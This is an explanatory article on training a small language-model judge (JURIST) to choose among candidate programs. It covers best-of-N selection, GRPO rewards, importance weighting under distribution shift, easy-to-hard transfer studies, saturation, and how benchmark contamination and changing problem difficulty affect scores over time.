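# Distribution shift between training pools and test problems, and how to build a meta set that resembles the test

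## Training pools, test problems and the judge that selects an answer

Supervised machine learning usually relies on the assumption that the data a model handles in use resemble its training data. Developers often break this assumption on purpose by training a model on plentiful, cheap data (the training pool) and then applying it to newer or harder problems. Statisticians call this mismatch distribution shift. One response is to keep the cheap data but give some of it more weight, using a small held-out collection of more realistic problems, the meta set, to set the weights.

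Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JURIST*, wanted a small language model that could pick the best of several computer programs written for the same task. They had hundreds of old contest problems to train it on, with programs written by fairly cheap models. But it would be used on newer and generally harder problems, with programs written by stronger models.

### Sampling several answers and choosing one

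The policy model writes the programs, and each program it writes for a problem is a candidate. Language models produce text with some randomness, so eight attempts at the same problem give eight candidates, perhaps three right and five wrong. Best-of-N selection uses this variation by sampling N candidates and choosing one to submit. If a model reads the candidates and makes the choice, that model is called a judge.

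Programming problems can be graded automatically because they come with unit tests, which are inputs paired with the outputs a correct program must produce. A program counts as correct if it passes all of them. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems on which the one submitted program passes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, also used pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k candidates passes. They point out that pass@k equals best-of-k selection by an oracle that already knows the test results.

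Unit tests are an easy way to label programs as correct or incorrect, but the labels are sometimes wrong. Chen and colleagues' benchmark, HumanEval, had 7.7 tests per problem on average. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that with 80 times as many tests, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%, because wrong programs had passed the original tests. Tests can also fail correct programs. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the reference solutions for 122 contest problems against the official tests, and a supposedly correct solution failed on 35 of those problems.

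The Codex results already showed that the method of selecting an answer matters a great deal. One fine-tuned version solved 37.7% of HumanEval with a single sample and 77.5% with 100 samples and an oracle to choose among them. Without the oracle, choosing the candidate with the highest average log-probability under the model itself solved 44.5%. This crude rule gained about seven of the roughly 40 points that the oracle gained from the extra samples.

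Drawing more samples does not close the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from a small Llama model on MATH, a set of mathematics word problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best accuracy from selecting an answer by majority voting or with a reward model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

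Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the arithmetic behind this. Success is the probability that a correct candidate exists, times the probability that the picker selects it given that it exists. Take a picker that accepts or rejects each candidate and then submits a random accepted one. If the policy model is right with probability $p$, and the picker accepts right answers at rate $\tau$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, then the chance of submitting a correct answer from N samples is

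$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad a=\tau p, \quad s=\tau p + f(1-p).$$

The second factor goes to 1 as N grows. The first is the picker's precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and does not depend on N. If $p$ is 0.3, $\tau$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.2, then with eight samples a correct candidate exists 94% of the time, but the system submits a correct answer only 65% of the time, and more samples cannot raise that above 66%. A picker that submits its top-scoring candidate has a similar limit, set by how often the very highest scores belong to correct answers.

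So the judge limits the gain from choosing among candidates, and that limit can be measured on a given test set. Qin and colleagues drew four candidates per problem from DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, a strong policy model. A random pick passes on 76.0% of their test problems, and an oracle, which picks a passing candidate whenever there is one, passes on 87.0%. All four candidates pass on 63.4% of the problems and none pass on 13.0%. The choice therefore matters on about 31 of the 131 problems, and a difference of a point or two between judges amounts to only a few problems.

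Instead of a judge that writes out its reasoning, a reward model can select the answer by giving each candidate a score and picking the highest. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score the whole response, from process reward models (PRMs), which score each step. To rank whole candidates with a PRM, one typically averages the step scores, as *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) does for programs, treating each function as a step. Scoring steps can improve selection. In the mathematics experiments of *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models trained on step-level feedback picked better from 500 candidates than models trained on outcomes, at every size of training set. But the steps have to be labeled, and the method that takes less effort, Monte Carlo labeling, is noisy. It labels a partial answer with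 the share of sampled completions that end correctly.

### How JURIST judges and learns

Qin and colleagues work with two benchmarks. LiveCodeBench (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, each labeled with its contest date, so an evaluator can limit a test to problems that appeared after the model's training data ended.

BigCodeBench has no such dates. Each of its 1,140 tasks requires a single function that combines calls to existing software libraries, and the tasks cover 139 libraries. Each task has 5.6 tests on average. A subset of 148 especially hard tasks is the test set for JURIST.

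The main JURIST judge is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, Qwen3-1.7B before its extra training. It reads a problem and two candidate programs, writes an analysis, and names the program it thinks more likely to pass every test. The prompt asks for five checks along the way:

- whether the code is complete
- whether the algorithm is right
- how it handles edge cases
- whether input and output follow the required format
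- whether it could crash or run too long

The judge receives the public example tests that come with the problem statement but not the hidden tests, and the programs are not run at this stage.

When there are more than two candidate programs, the judge compares them in pairs. In each round it compares a random pair that it hasn't compared before, and the program it prefers gets one vote. After at most eight rounds, the program with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. Eight rounds are enough to compare all six pairs of four candidates, but cover fewer than a third of the 28 pairs of eight candidates.

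Training uses the hidden tests again to check whether the judge chose a passing program. A correct choice earns a reward of 1, a wrong choice 0.5, and an output in the wrong format 0. No human grades the judge's written analysis, which gets credit only through the final choice.

Qin and colleagues train the judge on these rewards with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). ("Policy" means the model being trained, which here is the judge, not the model that writes the programs.) The judge writes 16 separate judgments for each pair of programs. GRPO takes each judgment's reward, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the judgments that scored above average more probable and the others less so. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to predict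 the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the computation the second model would need.

If 12 of the 16 judgments choose correctly and 4 choose wrongly, the average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so each correct judgment gets a value of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The values would be the same if wrong choices earned 0 instead of 0.5, since the normalisation removes any shift or stretch of the rewards. The 0.5 matters only when some judgment in the group has a format error, because a readable wrong answer then ranks above an unreadable one.

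If all 16 judgments are correct, every reward equals the average, and the standard formula gives no training signal. Qin and colleagues' code assigns such a group a small constant value, so a little signal remains. The judge therefore learns almost nothing from a problem it always gets right, which is a large part of the trouble with a training pool full of easy problems.

### Distribution shift and the importance weight

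Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for the correct output. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, define distribution shift as a difference between the joint distributions, $p_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x,y)$. For a judge, $x$ is a problem together with its candidates, and $y$ says which of them pass. Qin and colleagues identify three ways in which their training and test data differ:

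- Difficulty mismatch: the training problems are easier than the test problems.
- Task mismatch: the training problems differ from the test problems in kind, source or period.
- Trajectory mismatch: the training candidates come from different, usually weaker, policy models than the test candidates.

The textbook correction applies when only the inputs change and the right output for a given input stays the same, a situation called covariate shift. That is a fair description of judging code. Whether a program passes depends on the program and the problem, not on the year, provided the tests are equally strict in both sets. The correction gives each training sample the importance weight

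$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)},$$

so that inputs which are common in the test and rare in training count for more. Why it works takes one line. If $\ell(x)$ is the model's loss on input $x$, the weighted training average is

$$\int w(x)\,\ell(x)\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\,dx = \int \ell(x)\,p_{\text{test}}(x)\,dx,$$

because $p_{\text{train}}$ cancels. The right-hand side is the average loss on the test distribution, which is what one wanted to minimise all along.

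For example, suppose the training pool has 80% easy and 20% hard problems, and the test has half of each. Easy problems get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and hard ones a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A judge that errs on 10% of easy and 40% of hard problems has an unweighted training error of 16% and a weighted error of 25%, which equals its error on the test mix.

If the test includes a kind of problem that the pool lacks entirely, $p_{\text{train}}$ is zero for those inputs and the ratio is undefined. More importantly, the pool has no sample to attach a weight to. Fang and colleagues prove that the weighted objective equals the test loss for every model when the training data cover everything that can occur in the test, and is strictly smaller for every model when they do not. In the second case, training minimises a quantity that omits the loss on the uncovered inputs. They give a toy example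 in which the training points fill the left two squares of a two-by-two grid and the test points fill all four. Importance weighting works if the boundary learned on the left happens to extend correctly to the right, and fails completely otherwise.

In practice, the ratio also has to be estimated, because nobody can write down the probability of a contest problem with its candidate programs. JURIST never computes the ratio and instead sets its data weights by bi-level optimisation, which trains the judge on weighted data while adjusting the weights so that the trained judge does well on the meta set. Fang and colleagues note that earlier methods of this type share the weakness of importance weighting, since the model still learns only from the training pool. Weights can change how much each example in the pool counts, but they cannot add examples that the pool lacks.

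### Training pool, meta set and test set

The judge learns its parameters from the training pool. The data weights are learned from the meta set, which the judge does not train on directly. The test set is used to measure the result and does not influence the parameters or the weights.

Accuracy on the meta set would overstate the judge's accuracy, even though the judge never trained on that set. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, makes the general point that whether a data set gives an unbiased estimate depends on how it is used, not what it is called. In a simulated case in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), an analyst compares 50 models on the same 200 test cases and keeps the winner, which scores 92.0% on those cases but 86.0% on 200 fresh ones.

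Luck accounts for a gap of that size. With 200 cases and a true accuracy of 86%, the standard error is about 2.5 points, and the best of 50 equally good models will typically score a little more than two standard errors above its true accuracy. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes algorithms that make it safe to reuse held-out data by limiting what each query reveals to the analyst. Bi-level weighting has no such limit, because it uses the gradient of the meta loss directly to adjust the weights, repeatedly over a run of 20,000 iterations. Qin and colleagues therefore take their LiveCodeBench test problems from a later period than either of the other two sets.

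## Whether training on easy problems carries over to harder ones

Training a judge on a pool full of easy problems can fail in two ways. What the judge learns may not help on harder problems, or the judge may already solve the easy ones so reliably that training changes almost nothing. Most research has looked at whether the learning transfers, and the published results conflict. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how researchers measured difficulty and trained their models.

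### Early results in favour of easy data

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested models on hard questions after giving them either easy or hard examples to learn from. They summarised the outcome as the share of the supervision gap recovered:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

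All three terms are accuracies on the hard test questions, measured after easy examples, after hard examples, and with no examples. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% after hard ones, and 58% after easy ones, the easy examples recovered 80% of the gap.

The figure was usually between 70% and 100% across four question-answering datasets, with Llama-2 70B as the main model. Training on high-school science and mathematics questions prepared the model for college questions about as well as training on other college questions did. Hard examples also tend to cost more. When Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard example costs twice as much as an easy one, spending a fixed budget on easy examples rather than hard ones gave the better score on hard questions more often than not.

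These experiments used very little training data. The main results come from placing eight or ten examples in the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the experiments that did train parameters mostly used 160 examples. Hase and colleagues think such examples draw out knowledge the model picked up in pretraining. That would explain why the difficulty of the examples matters so little, but it also makes the results weak evidence about what happens when a model has to learn something new. Recovery also fell as the training examples got easier. On college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

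Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, studied models that write answers and models that score them separately. They trained on levels 1 to 3 of the MATH dataset, whose problems are rated from 1 to 5 in difficulty. For the models that write answers, leaving out the hard problems slightly lowered accuracy. With the better of two sets of training solutions, a 34-billion-parameter model scored 32.2% on a test of all five levels, compared with 35.4% when trained on all five. With the other set, the difference was less than one percentage point.

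Sun and colleagues also trained reward models on easy problems only, used them to score sampled solutions to the hard ones, and weighted a vote among the answers by those scores. They reasoned that checking a solution is easier than writing one, so the ability to check might carry over better to harder problems. The weighted vote beat a plain majority vote, most clearly on levels 4 and 5. With 1,024 samples per problem, the 34-billion-parameter system reached 52.5% on the whole test, while a plain vote over 256 samples reached at most 46.0%. This is encouraging for a judge of programs, which only has to choose among them. But the easy and hard problems came from the same collection of competition mathematics, so the kind of problem stayed the same between training and test.

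### The case for hard examples

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion for GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that trains the JURIST judge. They measured difficulty by letting each model attempt every training problem five or ten times before training. Then they trained separate copies of the model on the easiest 10% of the problems, the hardest 10%, a medium 10% and a random 10%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, test accuracy rose by the following numbers of percentage points:

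| Training subset | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10% | 3.5 | 8.3 | 14.9 |
| Medium 10% | 26.7 | 24.3 | 28.5 |
| Random 10% | 29.5 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| Hardest 10% | 34.2 | 39.4 | 37.3 |

Training on the hardest tenth of problems gave the best results for every model. It also gave the best results on a second task, tracking objects through a series of swaps, though each training subset for that task had only about 12 problems.

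The table is stronger evidence against training on easy problems than for training on hard ones. For all three models, a random tenth came within five points of the hardest tenth (about one point for Phi-4), while the easiest tenth trailed the random one by more than 20 points. So most of the hardest tenth's advantage over the easiest came from avoiding easy problems, which a random draw mostly does.

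Pikus and colleagues also tested whether the advantage extends to much harder problems, using a 2025 paper of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Only the copy of Qwen3-4B trained on the hardest subset beat the untrained model, scoring 40.0% against 33.3%. The paper has 15 questions, so that copy solved six within eight attempts each and the untrained model solved five, a difference that could easily be luck.

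### Difficulty measured on thousands of models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) returned to the question in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* with a finer measure of difficulty that involves no human opinion. They applied item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate each question's difficulty and each student's ability from the same record of right and wrong answers. They treated language models as the students, with existing results for 4,354 to 5,870 models per benchmark collected from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public website of benchmark scores.

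The version they chose has one parameter per question. If model $j$ has ability $\theta_j$ and question $i$ has difficulty $\beta_i$, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P(r_{ij}=1 \mid \theta_j, \beta_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model of ability 1 answers a question of difficulty 0 correctly 73% of the time, a question of difficulty 1 half the time, and a question of difficulty 2 only 27% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the recorded answers together.

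When every model has answered every question, the formula ranks the questions in the same order as the share of models that got them wrong. Kordi and colleagues also tried versions with more parameters, but these gave odd results. One placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale, because its extra parameters could account for the failures. Refitting the simple version on a random quarter of the models left the order of the questions almost unchanged.

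The six benchmarks were GSM8K, ARC (grade-school science), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), BIG-Bench Hard (a mixed set of reasoning tasks), MuSR (questions about long stories such as murder mysteries) and the hardest level of MATH. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions by difficulty and split them into ten equal bins, from 0 (easiest) to 9 (hardest). They then fine-tuned a model on one bin, tested it on the other nine, and subtracted the score it had on the same questions before fine-tuning. They repeated this for every bin and for seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

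The gains were mostly on bins close to the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-14B did well on the neighbouring bins after training on the easiest one, but the benefit faded quickly and was gone from about bin 5 upward. As the gap grew, accuracy could drop below that of the untrained model, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy. On BIG-Bench Hard, for example, training on the hardest bins made the model worse at easy questions. The pattern held across all seven models but varied considerably between benchmarks. ARC showed almost no gain on any bin. On GSM8K, the Qwen models transferred moderately well between bins, while the Llama models mostly did not.

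Some of this may have little to do with difficulty. Each bin holds a tenth of a benchmark, which is about 1,200 questions for MMLU-Pro but only 117 for ARC and about 76 for MuSR. Kordi and colleagues left two other benchmarks out of the main results because training on bins of fewer than 55 questions produced no measurable learning, and MuSR's bins are not much larger. Fine-tuning can also lower accuracy by itself. On MATH, training on the dataset's own solutions made every model less accurate, so the researchers replaced them with correct solutions written by Qwen and Llama models.

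Real training pools usually mix difficulties, as the JURIST pool does, but Kordi and colleagues trained on single bins and say they did not test mixtures. Their results are a good reason to expect trouble from a pool that contains only easy problems, but they are weaker evidence about a mixed pool with too many easy problems.

### Why human ratings are a poor guide

Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty scores with the usual human measures: school grade, expert rating, question or answer length, and number of reasoning steps. Most rank correlations were weak, between −0.3 and 0.3, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The strongest were 0.56 for answer length on MATH and 0.49 for number of reasoning steps on GSM8K, but neither relationship held on other benchmarks. The correlation for number of steps was −0.08 on MATH, and longer answers were associated with slightly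 easier questions on MMLU-Pro.

Their examples show the mismatch between a question's grade level and its difficulty bin. One third-grade science question asks what happens when a force pushes a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest bin, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. A college-level question about an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another was in the easiest bin. Answering it only requires knowing that such enzymes are called "transferases".

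A question's school grade mostly reflects when students are taught the subject. A language model is trained on college textbooks as well as third-grade ones, so specialised vocabulary is a much smaller obstacle for it than for a child. A question can be hard for a model for other reasons, such as a rounding step. One high-school question in the hardest bin asks for the minimum sample size for an opinion poll. The calculation gives 1,536.64, which must be rounded up, and the ten options include both 1,536 and 1,537. Wrong answer keys could also make a question look hard, but Kordi and colleagues found only five in the hardest bin of GSM8K, under 4% of the bin.

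If human ratings predict so poorly which questions are hard for models, an "easy" training set chosen by grade level contains many that are hard for the model. Training on it then covers much of the range of difficulty, which makes the good results on hard questions less surprising. Kordi and colleagues offer this as one reason why earlier work was too optimistic. It can't be the whole reason, because Hase and colleagues included one model-based measure of difficulty, and it gave similar results to the human measures.

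The measures of success also differed. Hase and colleagues tested how close easy examples come to matching hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues tested whether training beats no training. On ARC, the results agree more than the papers' titles suggest. Easy and hard examples in the prompt worked equally well in the 2024 experiments, and no bin helped much in the 2025 experiments.

### Cases where easy training did carry over

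Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, trained Qwen models on planning problems about how long a task takes when some steps can happen at the same time. For example, to mow a lawn, you take out the mower (5 minutes), check the fuel (5) and the parts (15), start the engine (5) and mow (60). If you can do the two checks at the same time, the job takes 85 minutes, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that must each wait for the one before. Such a problem can be drawn as a graph with a node for each step and an edge for each ordering constraint, and the total number of nodes and edges is a natural measure of difficulty.

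In one experiment the researchers trained only on the 802 problems with a total of 14 or less, and tested on larger ones too. They compared four training methods:

- plain supervised fine-tuning on the final answers, with no reasoning
- fine-tuning on reasoning written by a larger model
- fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning, kept when it led to the right answer
- GRPO

Every method except plain fine-tuning improved accuracy on the harder problems, and GRPO improved it most. Accuracy still fell as the problems grew.

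Two of the three successful methods are supervised, so the success does not depend on reinforcement learning. All three methods, including GRPO, have the model practise writing out its reasoning, and a procedure for finding the longest chain works on a graph of any size. The harder problems here required more steps of the same procedure. A hard contest problem often needs an algorithm that never comes up in the easy ones, so the planning result probably overstates how well training on easy problems would carry over for code. The same models also did badly when the problem kept its structure but changed its form. Training on explicit graphs did not reliably help with the same problems in ordinary language.

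Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) found in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* that problem difficulty hardly matters in on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, gives its own probability for each token. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely otherwise. The method does not use the correct answer to the problem.

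Li and colleagues formed three training sets of 25,000 mathematics problems: problems the teacher solved in all four attempts, problems it never solved, and a random selection. Students trained on the three sets reached nearly the same accuracy. On tests that include olympiad problems, training on grade-school problems alone gave over 80% of the improvement from the random set. Filtering by the student's own success also made little difference. In one pairing of teacher and student, average accuracy was 41.4% whether the training set kept all the problems, only those the student always failed, or only those it always solved. Removing just the problems it always solved raised accuracy to 42.0%, and the same filter raised it by 0.4 points in another pairing.

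This fits the results for GRPO fairly well. In distillation, the teacher gives feedback on every token, so the student can still learn from a problem it always solves. GRPO lacks this feedback and depends on the student solving a problem in some attempts and failing in others.

### Saturation

If a judge writes eight judgments of the same pair of programs and five are correct, JURIST's rewards average 0.8125, with a standard deviation of about 0.242. Each correct judgment therefore gets a value of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29.

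If all eight judgments are correct, the only signal left is the small constant in Qin and colleagues' code, which is 0.1 in size for each judgment. The absolute values add up to 0.8, compared with 7.7 in the mixed group, and they do not favour one judgment over another. The same is true if all eight are wrong, so an impossibly hard pair is as useless as a trivial one.

This can also happen with pairs that aren't trivial. A judge that is right 95% of the time will get all eight judgments right in 66% of groups of eight. With groups of 16, the size used to train JURIST, the figure is 44%. Larger groups include more of the rare mistakes but take more compute to generate.

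Qin and colleagues measured saturation in their training pool by having untrained Qwen3 models of three sizes judge samples eight times each. A sample counted as saturated if all eight judgments were right or all eight were wrong. Among easy problems, the saturated share was 38% for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, 64% for the 4-billion one and 70% for the 8-billion one. Among medium and hard problems, it was between 43% and 45% for the two larger judges.

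Most of the easy problems that gave no signal were ones the judge already answered correctly every time. The 8-billion-parameter judge was right all eight times on 66.7% of the easy problems but only 30.9% of the hard ones. A further 12% to 14% of the hard problems gave no signal because the judge was wrong every time. So the same pool becomes less useful as judges improve, and its easy problems lose value fastest. JURIST starts from the smallest of the three models, where the problem is mildest, although a round of supervised training before GRPO raised the share for easy problems to 41.7%.

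The contest sites' difficulty labels are only a rough guide to saturation. The 8-billion-parameter judge was right on 55% of its judgments for hard LeetCode problems but 71% for hard AtCoder problems, almost the same as for medium AtCoder problems. The labels reflect how hard it is to write a correct program, but the judge has to tell two given programs apart, and how hard that is depends on how obvious the mistakes are.

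Disagreement among the judgments also doesn't guarantee that there is something to learn. Before training, the smallest judge was right on 50% of its judgments for hard problems, which is what guessing would give if one program in each pair passes and the other fails. Guessing produces groups that mix right and wrong judgments, but which ones earn the higher reward then depends largely on luck, so training on them is noisy.

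Pikus and colleagues measured saturation during training instead of before it. They tracked the share of GRPO updates in which the answers to a problem earned different rewards. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this share was only 3.7% on the easiest tenth of problems and 34.1% on the hardest tenth, so about two thirds of the updates taught the model nothing even with the best subset. Across their experiments, a higher share went with a larger gain in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.66$).

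The most telling comparison is with a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, which started with much lower accuracy on GSM8K. For this model, 20.9% of updates on the easiest tenth were useful. Training on the easiest tenth raised its accuracy by 36.5 points, and training on the hardest tenth raised it by 40.3, so easy problems were nearly as good as hard ones for a model that had not yet mastered them. For GRPO, at least on grade-school mathematics, the main trouble with easy problems seems to be that strong models have nothing left to learn from them.

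Training on the JURIST pool improved the small judge's performance on hard problems. Over five evaluation runs, Qin and colleagues measured average scores on the hard test problems of 62.0% for the untrained judge, 67.2% after the supervised round, and 68.5% after GRPO on the pool with every sample weighted equally. The gain can't be credited to easy problems alone, because 23% of the pool is labeled hard. The GRPO step added only 1.3 points, less than the typical variation between runs. A perfect judge would reach only 75.4% on these problems with the candidates it had to choose from, so a better use of the same pool could add at most about seven points.

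## How test problems change with time

The JURIST training pool is both older and easier than the test set. Language models often score lower on problems that appeared after their training data ended, and there are three common explanations. The model may have seen the older problems and their solutions during pretraining (contamination), the newer problems may be harder, or their topics and sources may have changed, so that the model has had less practice with problems of that kind.

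The cause matters to anyone training a judge. Contamination makes scores on old problems too high, and reweighting the training pool does nothing about that. Harder or different problems are a real shift, which better weights might partly correct. Each explanation predicts a different pattern, though more than one can hold at once:

| Explanation | When scores fall | Which models lose points | What should remove the drop |
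|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | At each model's own cut-off date | Those that trained on the older problems | Rewording the problems |
| Harder problems | In the same months for every model | All of them, and human contestants too | Comparing problems of equal difficulty |
| New topics or sources | When the mix of problems changes | Those with little practice on the new kinds | Comparing within one platform and topic |

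### The drops in LiveCodeBench

The best-known early evidence of contamination in code came from LiveCodeBench (Jain et al., 2024), which plotted models' scores on LeetCode problems by month of release, starting in May 2023. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter code models, released in September 2023, did much worse on problems released after August. The base version's pass@1 fell from about 60% on the May problems to about 0% on the September ones. GPT-4o's score fell on problems from November 2023 onward, right after its stated cut-off. Codestral, another code model, scored 36.5% on problems released up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

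Harder problems are unlikely to have caused the drops in scores, because GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and Claude 3 showed no comparable drop over the same months. The drops occurred mainly on LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder stayed fairly stable. A change in LeetCode's problems could explain the difference between the sites, but it would have lowered the other models' scores too.

The data include only about 18 LeetCode problems per month, so a single month's score has a standard error of up to 12 points. Claude 3 also doesn't fit the contamination explanation well. Its cut-off date of August 2023 falls within the period, but its scores did not drop afterwards, so passing a cut-off date evidently doesn't always lower a model's score.

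*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) examines the same question across programming languages. GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the Java tasks from before its cut-off but only 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, its score fell from 35.8% to 21.6%, while its scores in OCaml and Haskell were low throughout and changed little. The paper attributes this difference to pretraining data containing little OCaml or Haskell, which left less to memorise. But low scores have little room to fall, so much the same pattern could appear if the later problems were harder.

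### Comparing models with different cut-off dates

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, turned the comparison between models into a formal test. For a model $m$, a group of reference models $c$ and a date $t$, they calculate

$$J_m(t) = (\bar s_m - \bar s_c)_{\text{before}} - (\bar s_m - \bar s_c)_{\text{after}},$$

where $\bar s$ is the average pass@1 on LiveCodeBench problems from the 160 days before or after $t$. If the problems become harder for everyone at $t$, both averages fall equally and the subtraction cancels the change. The reference models have cut-offs in 2025, later than all the dates tested, so their own contamination shouldn't change abruptly at any of those dates.

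At GPT-4o's cut-off, October 2023, GPT-4o lost 9.0 points relative to the reference models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 1.7. At Claude's cut-off, April 2024, Claude lost 9.5 points and GPT-4o gained 5.0. Only the two losses at a model's own cut-off were statistically significant. Claude lost more at December 2024, 12.8 points, but the confidence interval for that loss was about five times as wide as the others because the window ran past the end of the data. Rising difficulty can't easily explain why each model's relative score dropped at a different date.

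Comparing one model's scores before and after its cut-off gives much weaker evidence of contamination. Zhang and Stadie show this with forecasting questions whose answers became known only after the models' cut-offs, so no model could have memorised them. Four of five leading models still did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model legitimately knows more about events close to its cut-off, and this knowledge goes stale with time. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate this effect from contamination, however many questions are added. They therefore assume that knowledge goes stale gradually while memorised answers stop at the cut-off, so a sudden jump at the cut-off indicates contamination. Staleness is probably a smaller problem for contest programming than for news, since the standard algorithms change little.

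Finding no sudden drop in scores proves less than finding one. *InteractBench* (2026) reports no sudden drop for six recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on programming problems sorted by year. But its curves show the average score on all problems after a given year, which smooths out sudden changes. If a model scored 60% on each of the six years before its cut-off and 40% on each of the two years after it, the curve would fall gradually from 55% to 40%.

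### Rewording the problems

A model that has memorised a problem should lose some of its advantage when the wording changes. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same algorithms still solved them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o score lower on original problems from after their training cut-offs, but they showed no clear drop on the rewritten versions. Since the required algorithms hadn't changed, memory of the original text is the most likely cause of the original drop. Rewriting can also make a problem clearer or more confusing, so the control isn't perfect.

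The same researchers found a similar contrast in mathematics and physics. They had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions based on theorems from papers posted over 26 months. On average, eight models scored 2.2 points higher on questions from papers posted after their cut-offs. But when three of the models filled in blanks in abstracts from the same set of papers, their accuracy was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on abstracts posted after the cut-offs.

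A flat score over time does not show that a model is free of contamination. Zhang and colleagues checked this with OLMo 2, whose training data is public, using 40 papers known to be in that data. For each question, they ranked a sample of 10,000 training documents by their estimated influence on the model's answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones.

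Other methods don't depend on accuracy. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) measures how a model's confidence changes when the prompt includes other examples from the same benchmark. For six models, the resulting contamination score was typically 5 to 15 points higher on editions of annual benchmarks released before the model's cut-off than on later editions.

Contamination seems to distort scores less for newer models. *BenchChecker* (2026) compares reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, with results after removing contamination. The discrepancy shrank from 42.5% for models from 2023 to 5.2% for models from 2025, probably because a model that can fix a bug on its own gains little from having seen the fix.

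### Harder problems and changed content

Checking whether problems have become harder requires a measure of difficulty that does not come from the models under test. *MathArena* (2025) compares models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME with the scores of human contestants at the same rank in each year. If the 2025 exam was simply harder, models' scores should have fallen about as much as people's. Instead, many models did 10% to 20% better on the 2024 exam than the human results would predict, and QwQ-Preview-32B did about 40% better. This comparison assumes that an exam that is harder for people is harder for models to a similar degree. Kordi and colleagues found that human ratings of individual questions are a poor guide to their difficulty for models. Averages over a whole exam may be more reliable.

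Newer problems aren't always harder. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed roughly the same share of software issues from each quarter between early 2024 and early 2025, apart from a slight dip in late 2024.

Average scores can also fall because the mix of problems has changed. Suppose a model solves 80% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones in two different years, while the share of hard problems rises from 30% to 60%. Its average falls from 65% to 50%, even though its accuracy at each level is unchanged. Comparing only problems with the same difficulty label removes this effect, as long as the labels keep their meaning over time. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) similarly warns that raw accuracy by topic can mislead, because some topics have harder problems than others.

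Changed content is easiest to see in code that depends on software libraries, as the BigCodeBench tasks do. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests models on successive versions of libraries such as PyTorch. With each release, models' scores on functions that change between versions fell further behind their scores on stable functions. If the models had memorised the test items, their scores should have stayed flat across versions. Longer reasoning raised the scores of models such as GPT-5.1, but the gap widened at the same rate.

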